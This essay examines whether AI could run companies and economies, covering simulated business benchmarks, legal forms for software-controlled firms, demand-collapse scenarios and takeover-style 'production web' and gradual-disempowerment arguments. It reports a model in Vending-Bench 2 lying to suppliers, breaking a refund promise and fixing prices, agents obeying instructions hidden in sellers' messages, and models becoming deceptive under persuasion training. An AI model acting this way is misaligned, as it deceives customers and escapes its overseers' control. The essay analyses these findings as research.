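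A real shop has fewer customers trying to make it fail, so these trials probably exaggerate how often an AI manager would be fooled. In most other ways, the trials were easier than running a real business. The shops had no rent, payroll or taxes, and someone else dealt with anything that went badly wrong. A competent person could run such a shop in a few hours a week, so success would show only that AI can handle a small part of management. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

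### Simulated businesses

Simulations can test how well an AI runs a business without putting real money or goods at risk. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers who may overcharge it or go out of business. The score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

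Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it followed them literally. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with several competing machines, it proposed that they all charge the same prices, and celebrated when they did. When a competitor ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a large markup.

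Some of the model's remarks suggested that it had identified the setting as a simulation, so it might or might not behave better with real customers. An owner who wanted high profits might not look closely at its conduct. Price-fixing would be a particular problem for Patel's argument, because he relies on competition to keep large AI firms responsive to what customers want. AI managers that readily fixed prices with one another would weaken that competition.

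AI buyers could weaken it too. In *Into the mist*, Clark (2026) described Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents posted messages to one another. He asked what would happen once such agents had a currency to trade in, or began paying people to do tasks for them. Microsoft had already tested a simple version of this trade in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation it published in November 2025. In a typical experiment, 100 AI agents acting for customers dealt with 300 agents acting for businesses such as restaurants. The customers' agents searched, asked for offers and paid.

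The agents did well when they had a short list of suitable businesses. With more businesses to choose from, most still contacted only a few, and their choices got worse. They strongly favoured the first offer they received, so the speed of a reply influenced their choices 10 to 30 times as much as the quality of the offer. Some models followed hidden instructions in a seller's messages and sent that seller all their payments, although others resisted.

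In a market like that, a company would gain more from replying a second sooner than from making a better chair. But the experiment used invented customers and businesses, and models from 2025. A real buyer who kept receiving bad chairs would switch agents. The experiment shows how a market of AI agents can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

### Who can own and direct a company?

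An AI system that could manage a company well would still need somebody's legal authority to do it. Only a legal person can own property, sign a contract or be sued. People and organisations such as companies are legal persons, but no major legal system currently treats software as one. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that explicitly deny AI legal personhood.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be a human being, while in Britain a company needs at least one human director. A limited liability company (LLC), another American form of business, has looser rules. Its owners, called members, can run it themselves or appoint a manager, which can be another company, and they can set most of its rules in a private agreement.

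Directors can follow software's advice every time, but they remain responsible for supervising the company, and shareholders can sue them if they stop paying attention. The law requires a corporation to have human directors but can't ensure that they think through its decisions. A director who approves 500 AI decisions a day without reading them may be breaching her duties, but nobody is likely to find out unless something goes wrong.

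When an AI makes a mistake, the company that uses it usually pays. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 in damages after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The owners of a company normally risk only what they have invested, so if an AI-run company caused $10 million of harm but had only $50,000 in assets, its victims could go largely uncompensated. The same is true of human-run companies, but a human manager may fear losing her career or going to prison.

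### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks software could gain most of the powers of a legal person without any new law. He set out the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Someone sets up an LLC with herself as its only member. She writes an agreement that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides, and transfers money to the company. Then she resigns. The company still exists as a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, but it has no human owner and the software controls it.

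But under the model act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the company's own agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would be unlikely to accept a company that is permanently without members. Scherer seems right, because the 90-day limit gives a company time to find a new member, for instance after its only one dies, and a judge would have little reason to let a founder use it to do away with owners altogether. State laws also differ, and a legislature could rule out such companies by adding one sentence to its LLC law.

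Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the danger in Bayern's idea more seriously. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that states and countries compete for the fees that companies pay to register, so some would probably tolerate companies controlled by software. A company banned in one place could register in another.

Such a company would still have practical problems. American banks generally have to identify at least one individual who controls a company before they open an account for it, and suppliers, such as landlords, may want somebody they can sue. The company could avoid needing a bank by paying in cryptocurrency, but that would not give suppliers anybody to sue.

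A company without members is also rarely necessary. An owner who wants AI to run her business can keep her shares, appoint herself director and do what the software recommends. She still collects the profit and can replace the software if she dislikes the results. Bayern's method is useful only if nobody is meant to receive the profit or be able to stop the company, and few investors would fund a company on those terms.

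## Who would buy what an AI economy produces?

A company that AI runs from top to bottom still has to sell its products to somebody, and most customers today live on wages. If AI did all the work and nobody earned a wage, the company might seem to have no customers left. The writer Martin Ford argued this in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar case in *Who Owns the Future?*

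Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the argument with an island where ten owners and 100 workers live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. Fishermen replaced by self-operating nets move to harvesting coconuts and can afford more fish than before. Then a machine takes over the coconut harvest, and the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

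This depends on the owners never wanting anything but fish and coconuts. It also depends on their controlling the beach, because otherwise the workers could go back to fishing by hand, like the people in Restrepo's zone without AI.

### Citrini's crisis of 2028

The best-known recent version of the argument is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm CitriniResearch. The firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Even so, Bloomberg suggested in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the memo had helped cause that week's dip in the stock market.

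In the scenario, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Laid-off workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and replace more staff with AI to protect their profits. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and as hundreds of thousands of people like her look for such work, drivers' pay falls too. Spending drops sharply because the top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and labour's share of income has fallen to 46%, from 56% in 2024. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates among people.

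But of the $30 million that the company no longer pays its workers, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if these recipients spend and invest less of the money than the workers would have.

The trading firm Citadel Securities made this point in its reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It argued that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do but still spend some of it, and that they can invest the rest or governments can tax it. A lasting collapse would require AI to replace nearly all labour while governments did nothing and investors found almost nothing to invest in. Citadel Securities also expected computing to become more expensive if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, which would slow the spiral.

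The firm also argues from national accounting. Every dollar of measured output is also a dollar of consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so output can't boom while all of these collapse. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", but it doesn't rule out a recession, because the accounts also balance when output and spending fall together. In CitriniResearch's scenario, output does fall in 2027.

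Citadel Securities also pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. That is weak evidence against the scenario, because the surge in unemployment claims it describes doesn't come until the third quarter of 2027.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison more sympathetic to CitriniResearch, with the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when Britain's output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named the pause, thinks that Britain and America entered another one in the early 1970s. The comparison supports CitriniResearch's fears about wages but not its fears about demand, since British industry kept finding buyers while wages stagnated. But most British workers still had wages, so we can't infer from the pause what would happen if wages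 disappeared.

### A slump, or no buyers ever again?

A slump during the transition is a serious possibility, partly because people's debts stay fixed when pay and prices fall. Suppose a couple earns $180,000 a year and pays $60,000 of it on a mortgage, which leaves $120,000 to spend. If AI halves both their pay and all prices, they earn $90,000, still owe $60,000, and have $30,000 left. That buys what $60,000 used to buy, so they have to halve their purchases even though their pay goes as far as it did before. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and CitriniResearch fears that even borrowers with excellent credit would eventually stop paying.

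Governments could fight this kind of slump with less risk of inflation than usual, because factories and data centres with spare capacity could meet the extra demand. But they would have to act in time, and in CitriniResearch's scenario politicians are still arguing in 2028.

Imas calculates how deep such a slump could be. In his simplest model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. People also spend a baseline amount whatever their income. If labour's share of income is 60%, the average extra dollar leads to 62 cents of spending. Firms produce only what people buy, so with baseline spending of 38, output *Y* satisfies

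*Y* = 38 + 0.62*Y*

which gives an output of 100. Then AI cuts labour's share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. People already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. The average extra dollar now leads to just 23.5 cents of spending, and output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

With the new baseline of 40, output would shrink as soon as labour's share fell below 57%. By CitriniResearch's own figures, America's labour share fell from 64% to 56% between 1974 and 2024. The economy still grew a great deal, because people found new things to buy and invest in. The large drop in the example therefore comes mainly from the assumptions that people's wants hardly grow and that nobody invests.

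When Imas adds investment to the model, the economy initially invests 15% of its output. After AI arrives, it would have to invest more than 50% to keep output at 100. Interest rates would normally fall until borrowers took up all the savings, but they can't fall far below zero because savers can hold cash instead. If firms don't want to invest that much even at the lowest possible rate, output drops to about 37.

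Imas considers investing half of all output unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects, but an AI boom could supply them. In the extreme scenario by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, the economy has to build extra capital worth more than half of GDP every year until 2030, so it would be short of savings. A slump seems more likely if AI running on existing chips replaces many office workers, because owners would then receive much more income but have little new to build.

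Standard growth models can miss this danger. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, criticises them for treating the population as one average person (a "representative agent"). A shift of income from people who spend to people who save can't matter in such a model. The AI layoff trap is a separate problem, because it can make firms automate too much even if investors put all savings to use.

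The lack of buyers would be permanent, rather than a slump, only if the owners never chose to buy more, invest more or give anything away, and governments left their income alone. But owners who wanted nothing more would lose nothing they cared about if a government taxed their unused output. Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, because automation would take time, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would respond before output fell. He still expects weaker demand to slow growth.

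An economy could also shrink for the opposite reason, that people save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, which Imas summarises, Benzell and colleagues model an economy in which young people save for retirement out of their wages. Longer-lasting software raises programmers' pay at first, but later lowers it by competing with them. Young people then save less, so there is less money to replace machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. If people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a long time to notice the decline.

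### Ascended Economy?

Those models assume that production ultimately has to serve people. Scott Alexander questions this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he says the philosopher Nick Land inspired. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

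The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that designs batteries, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change is profitable. Next, a software-run investment fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. Eventually the whole economy works this way. It builds mines, railways and robots and shows all the usual signs of growth, but Alexander calls it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

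Ordinary competition explains the changes to the company's staff, but not why the company would lose the mother as a customer. Replacing her would save it nothing, so she would stop buying batteries only if trucking firms could outbid her for them or if she had no money left.

Alexander raises a similar objection himself. If we start with only people, the first companies have to sell to people. The next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company serves people directly or indirectly. He thinks people would also be the "stockholders of last resort", because even if companies own other companies, the chain of ownership has to end with a person. He isn't certain of this, and adds "is this right?"

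He sees two ways the economy could still stop serving human purposes by accident. One is a closed production loop, in which companies sell only to each other. In his example, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could end up "tiling the universe with steel and mining-robots" whether or not anyone wanted either.

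Alexander cites a real accidental loop, in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed at more than $20 million. This is weak support, because raising a listed price costs a seller nothing, whereas somebody has to pay for a mine before its ore can be made into steel.

The other way is gradual drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each does something slightly different from what its customers want, the mine might end up doing something nobody wants. For example, if each layer keeps 99% of the purpose it receives and the errors never cancel out, only about 37% is left after a hundred layers.

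Customers at every layer can refuse to pay for what they don't want, which keeps errors from simply accumulating. Drift is more of a danger where useless work makes money. Alexander's example is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. He doesn't know how much of an economy could consist of such things.

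An economy that grew much faster than the human population could also become absurd while still serving people, for example by shipping glacier water from Pluto to the very rich. Alexander thinks this could be good for a while, if governments or charities gave everyone shares. He worries more that companies run by AI would be almost impossible to regulate. A ride-sharing service could run on borrowed computing power and take payment in cryptocurrency, with no office for the police to close. He doesn't predict an ascended economy, because he expects superintelligent AI to transform the world before one could develop.

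### The steel loop in numbers

Whether Alexander's two companies could grow without outside customers depends on how much steel a robot mines, how much steel a new robot needs, and how quickly robots wear out. Suppose each robot mines 3 tonnes of steel a year, a new robot takes 2 tonnes, and 10% of robots wear out each year. If the companies start with 100 robots, they mine 300 tonnes in the first year, enough for 150 new robots. Ten old ones wear out, so the companies end the year with 240, a growth rate of 140%. After ten years at that rate, they have about 634,000 robots.

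If each robot mined only 0.15 tonnes, 100 robots would produce enough steel for 7.5 new ones while 10 wore out. The loop would shrink by 2.5% a year even if it reinvested everything. It would break even at 0.2 tonnes per robot.

| Steel mined per robot each year | Share of steel used for new robots | Yearly change in robots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 100% | +140% |
| 3 tonnes | 50% | +65% |
| 3 tonnes | 6.7% | 0% |
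| 0.15 tonnes | 100% | −2.5% |

In the third row, people can take 93% of the steel every year without the number of robots falling. A loop productive enough to grow quickly without people could therefore also supply them with a large share of its output.

The mathematician John von Neumann published a general theory of such loops in 1937. His model can include any number of goods and production processes. Each process turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs one period later, and machines that haven't worn out count among the outputs. If *A* lists the inputs, *B* lists the outputs and *x* is the scale of each process, the fastest balanced growth is the largest *α* for which

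*xB* ≥ *αxA*

Each period's output must therefore cover inputs *α* times as large as the last period's. In the productive steel loop, *α* is 2.4.

Von Neumann also showed that, in equilibrium, the interest rate equals the growth rate. In the steel loop, a robot costs 2 tonnes of steel. A year later, its owner has 3 tonnes of steel and, on average, nine-tenths of a robot, worth 1.8 tonnes. That makes 4.8 tonnes, or 2.4 times what she put in, a return of 140%.

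In von Neumann's model, workers receive only the necessities of life, which count as inputs like a machine's fuel, and all other output goes back into production. The same mathematics would apply if machines replaced the workers. But von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply of natural resources, and in a real economy a shortage of one part could stop growth. For example, robots might build more robots, but each new one might need a special chip from an outside factory that can make only 50 a year. If a tenth of the robots wore out each year, their number would level off at 500, because the 50 new robots would only replace the 50 that wore out.

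### Who would pay for the loop?

Von Neumann's mathematics shows how fast a loop could grow if somebody reinvested everything, but not why anybody would. Someone has to buy the first robots, and then keep choosing more robots over anything else the steel could be used for.

An ordinary investor might do this for a while. If she leaves her 100 robots alone for ten years and then starts taking 93% of the steel, she gets nearly 1.8 million tonnes a year, compared with 280 tonnes if she had started at once. During those ten years the loop sells nothing to people, so its sales would look like those of Alexander's pointless economy. But she plans to use the steel eventually and can order the robots to make something else.

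Some owners might reinvest all their profits for life, because they want to be richer than everyone else or simply like to see their fortune grow. The loop would then serve a human desire, although nobody would consume what it made. This might not last, since the owners' heirs could prefer to spend the money on houses and holidays.

States in an arms race have a stronger reason to keep reinvesting. Suppose two rival states each start with 100 robots. If one uses all of its steel for new robots and the other gives half to its citizens, after five years the first has about 8,000 robots and the second about 1,200. The second state may decide that falling so far behind is too dangerous and stop giving steel to its citizens. Governments can also fund reinvestment through taxes, even if no private investor would. In the 1930s, Soviet planners similarly put steel and machinery ahead of consumer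 goods, partly because they feared war.

### Could AI systems be the customers?

Machines can create demand without enjoying what they use. A data centre buys electricity, for example, even if machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, as CitriniResearch jokes. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out that economists treat what people use as consumption and what machines use as investment. He instead describes both people and machines as entities that use resources to maintain and multiply themselves, and that supply work in return.

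Suppose each machine needs one unit of output a year for upkeep. The first machines add three units each, which leaves two for people. Land and energy are limited, so each further machine adds less than the one before. People have the most when the last machine adds one unit. Any machines beyond that point use more than they add, so people have less.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand. He concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". In his account, where the economy ends up depends on who controls resources. AI systems could start with some property and accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. None of this requires consciousness,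 and he gives computer viruses as an example.

He is right that an economy without human customers could function, but that doesn't show how AI systems would come to control its resources. Software can't legally own property, so for now an AI can spend only what people or companies let it spend. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on behalf of people, who remain the final customers.

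The connection to a person could weaken without any change in the law. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that agents that can do long, complex tasks with little human oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. Suppose a woman tells an agent to make her fund grow as fast as possible, then stops checking on it. If the steel loop returns 140%, the agent keeps buying robots. Her fund now finances the loop, although she never asked for a loop and the agent may have no desires of its own. This seems a more likely way for a loop to begin than two companies starting one by accident. But the owner, her heirs or a court could still end it as long as the agent obeyed them.

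Alexander also imagines a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run charity to fund mathematical research forever. If it held 0.1% of all money, 99.9% of spending would still follow human wishes, though that share would shrink over time if charities like this reinvested more than people do.

*The Autofac Era*, an online essay, predicts that if nobody builds AGI within five years, AI will probably do much of the economy's work while human consumers continue to drive all economic activity. In the debate that followed, a reader raised Alexander's battery company as an alternative. The reply was that automating consumption would remove the reason for producing anything, and that people who automated their businesses would still want to consume. According to the reply, when part of an economy has come to serve only itself in the past, it has collapsed like any other bubble.

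Another participant answered that whoever controlled money and AI might want expansion and weapons, and could make everything they needed more cheaply than they could buy it from ordinary people. The other side thought people would foresee this and could still threaten those in control.

The bubble argument works well against a loop that needs new investors, who put money in because they expect to take more out and will stop if nobody wants the steel. It is weaker against a loop that already makes everything it needs, because that loop doesn't depend on outside money. If the mining company's shares became worthless, its shareholders would be ruined, but the robots could keep mining until someone made them stop. The argument also assumes that the AI has no goals of its own, so it doesn't answer Korinek.

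## Would economic incentives or AI goals set the economy's direction?

Some AI researchers think that if AI systems ran most companies, competition would shape the economy's direction much more than the systems' goals would. If so, building AI that shares its owners' goals might not be enough to keep the economy serving people.

Suppose 100 chair companies each have a different AI manager. Some managers want to make comfortable chairs, some want to keep carpenters in work, and some only want to grow. The cheapest way to make a chair costs $30, and competition has pushed the price down to $31. A manager that spends $80 a chair on carpenters soon runs out of money, and one that spends an extra $5 on comfort survives only if customers will pay for it. After ten years, nearly all the remaining companies use the $30 method, so an observer couldn't tell from their methods what their managers had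 wanted.

The claim is that only companies that operate profitably survive strong competition. Changing the goals of AI systems would change which companies fail, but hardly change how the survivors operate.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, an economy escapes human control, although no single person or AI system is to blame.

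The scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, start trading mainly with each other because they can agree deals faster. Robotic factories let them build almost anything, so together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

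People do very well at first, because the web sells them goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies that auditors can't trace. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Competition law is little help, since it depends on showing harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the companies have well-defended facilities and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

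Critch links his story to Alexander's ascended economy, but the companies in Critch's story keep human customers happy until they no longer need to. Sales to people would therefore not fall early enough to serve as a warning.

He then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. Stricter countries then relax their rules. In the fastest version, automated organisations win public support by building free homes for about a billion people.

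Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Competition could keep automation going in a similar way, because a company that declines to automate either does so later or loses business to one that did. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains that it applies where roles and market structure, such as monopolies, unions and regulation, explain an outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

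If the process is as robust as Critch thinks, fixing or shutting down one AI system wouldn't stop it. He recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building AI that strongly opposes pushing people aside. His retellings make it plausible that the order of events doesn't matter, but they aren't evidence that the ending is likely, because he chose the ending of every version himself.

### When institutions no longer need people's work

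*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more general reason to expect such a process to go badly for people. It argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because her own work is useful to somebody. The economy looks after people without anyone having to plan it, because it couldn't run without them.

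People also steer the economy deliberately, for example by striking, boycotting companies or refusing to work in a harmful industry. These methods depend on people's work and income too. A strike that stops a factory from making $1 million of chairs a day puts heavy pressure on its owner. If AI does all the work except some cleaning, a strike by the cleaners may cost the owner only a few thousand dollars.

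Besides competition and the ease of copying AI, Kulveit and colleagues describe two pressures that would speed up the shift to AI labour. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social insurance when they hire people, but face few comparable rules when they use AI. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon. A student who thinks AI will translate contracts well in five years has little reason to spend four years learning to do it. If many students make the same choice, firms will struggle to find translators and have another reason to buy AI.

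Governments could also lose a reason to look after their citizens. A government that gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on wages loses income when people are ill or poorly educated. If that share came from taxes on data centres instead, its finances would depend much more on cheap electricity than on healthy citizens. The companies that own the data centres could also use their growing wealth to influence policy, making it harder for voters to correct the problem.

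Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people now direct all $100 of an economy's spending, and later direct $200 out of $10,000. They would be relatively disempowered, because they would control only 2% of spending despite being twice as rich. Their disempowerment would become absolute if AI outbid them for land and energy, or if companies stopped supplying necessities because people had too little money to make it worthwhile.

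Pensioners show that a society can support people whose work it doesn't need, but they can vote, and they live among workers who expect to need pensions themselves. Qatar, Barnett and his co-authors' example, also depends on people's work, though mostly that of migrants. Neither case shows how a government would behave if it needed nobody's labour. Kulveit and colleagues identify one protection for people that full automation would remove, but it is much less clear that the others, such as law, voting and concern for other people, would then fail.

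*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption matters because a recession, a war or a political backlash could interrupt progress while people still had the power to change course.

### Selection among AI systems

Another argument compares the economy to evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people could copy and redesign minds, and minds that spent time on friendship, art or play competed with minds that only worked. The minds that only worked could afford more copies of themselves and might eventually take over. Workers might also hand over more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy was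 full of complicated activity but had nobody who could enjoy it. Bostrom thought only global coordination could reliably prevent this.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies the same reasoning to AI development in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variants that differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread much more widely than others. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which summarises the argument, selection often favours "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. For example, an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well counts as selfish, because it reduces human control.

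Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose 99% of AI agents ask permission before taking important steps and 1% don't. If the agents that don't ask multiply 5% faster each year, they will make up half of the total in about 94 years. If they multiply 50% faster, it will take about 11 years. Even if Hendrycks is right about the direction, selection could be too slow to matter or too fast for regulators to keep up with.

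People also do much of the selecting. Dog breeders chose friendly, obedient animals for thousands of years, which produced an animal that likes people. Buyers of AI can similarly choose systems that obey them. This protects them well against traits they can see and dislike, but poorly against traits they can't see or that come with something they want, such as the greater intelligence that the engineers in the example want in a successor.

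### Selection among owners

Selection could also change who owns the economy. Suppose two sisters each inherit $1 million and earn 10% a year. Ada reinvests everything, while Beth spends half of her returns. After 50 years Ada has $117 million and Beth has $11.5 million, so Ada controls about 91% of their combined wealth.

Ada's lead grows like this only if four premises hold: the sisters' heirs keep the same habits, the gap between their growth rates lasts, their property is secure, and there is no agreement to stop the race. The table shows what happens to the lead when one premise fails.

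| What changes | Ada's family's wealth compared with Beth's after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 times |
| The two families swap habits after 25 years | Equal |
| Returns fall from 10% to 2% after 20 years | 3.4 times |
| A government takes 90% of the larger fortune in year 50 | Almost equal |
| A law from the start lets nobody reinvest more than 60% of returns | 1.6 times |

The premise about habits is weak for human families, because rich people's grandchildren often enjoy spending money. It would be much stronger for an AI-run fund, which could follow the same instruction for centuries. But returns may fall if more and more robots have to share the same land and energy.

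Beth is also poorer only relative to Ada. She is more than eleven times as rich as when she started, and her yearly spending has risen from $50,000 to more than $500,000. If she had spent only 5% of her returns instead of half, she would have $93 million, and Ada would be 1.26 times as rich as her. An owner therefore doesn't have to give up everything she values to keep most of her influence.

We also can't infer what Ada wants from the fact that she saves. She may love money for its own sake, or she may plan to build hospitals in year 51. She would behave the same way for 50 years in either case, so selection would favour both motives equally over that time. Selection among owners rewards patience, and patient owners can still care about people.

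### Moloch's Bargain

Competition could also change how AI systems behave if companies train them to win customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in simulated markets. Its title refers to Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about systems that everyone hates but nobody manages to leave.

El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second training method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

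They then had each trained model compete with its untrained original on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the texts for claims that misrepresented the product or amounted to disinformation. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Texts with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
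| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the other. In one case the trained Qwen model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, with more attacks on political enemies.

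El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which sounds more dramatic than it is. The 6.3% is how far the trained model's share of contests rose above half, not an increase in revenue. It also comes from simple training on the preferred pitches, whereas the 14.0% comes from training with text feedback. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 products tested. The Qwen sales model became more deceptive but won hardly any more contests, so its deception didn't bring the commercial reward implied by "bargain" in the paper's title.

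When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading sales claims and populism still rose. But on average across models and training methods, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The increase in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. But these people only read the pitches. A customer who received a case made of the wrong material could return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users might reduce deception.

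The experiment also had no rival companies during training, and each model competed only with its own alternative drafts. A monopoly that trained its AI to sell more could get the same result. The experiment therefore shows what training for sales can do. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to train AI this way.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but a later study with a different task found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical London trials. The only substantial reward was for raising a simulated juror's belief that the accused was guilty. On average, Qwen3-8B raised a sceptical juror's belief from 10% to about 47% before training and to about 96% after. Invented claims rose from about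 one per trial to more than six. The models also made more invented claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

These inventions weren't all deliberate lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that their own claims were false, even when asked outside the trial. An AI can therefore come to mislead people without anyone, including the AI, planning to. The designers could reduce the problem. Wei and colleagues best balanced honesty and persuasion by combining guidance on acceptable methods, some training on honest examples and a penalty for misleading or coercive ones. Sound arguments were also associated with success in the trials, so honest persuasion could earn rewards too.

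Market rules can have a similar effect, though competition may weaken them. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers traded in a simulated online market. When the market combined reputation scores with warrants, a way for sellers to back their claims, deception fell almost to zero, even among sellers facing higher fees or heavy debts. In a price war, however, deception was about as common as with reputation scores alone. Of the findings from these experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that competition itself erodes honesty, although sellers and buyers still did better with the warrants than without them.

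However, more deception doesn't always win more business. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that AI agents bidding against each other usually deceived even without being told they could. Explicit permission made them deceive more but didn't help them win. If customers punish lies, selection for profit can favour honesty.

### Would aligned AI prevent the bad outcome?

Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, disputed Critch's conclusion. He agreed that competition would force companies to automate and invest efficiently, but said it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI chief executive served its shareholders would join the production web and produce as efficiently as any other, but would still hand over its wealth when the shareholders asked for it. Christiano argued that if shareholders lose control in Critch's story, some AI system must have stopped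 doing what they wanted, which is an alignment failure.

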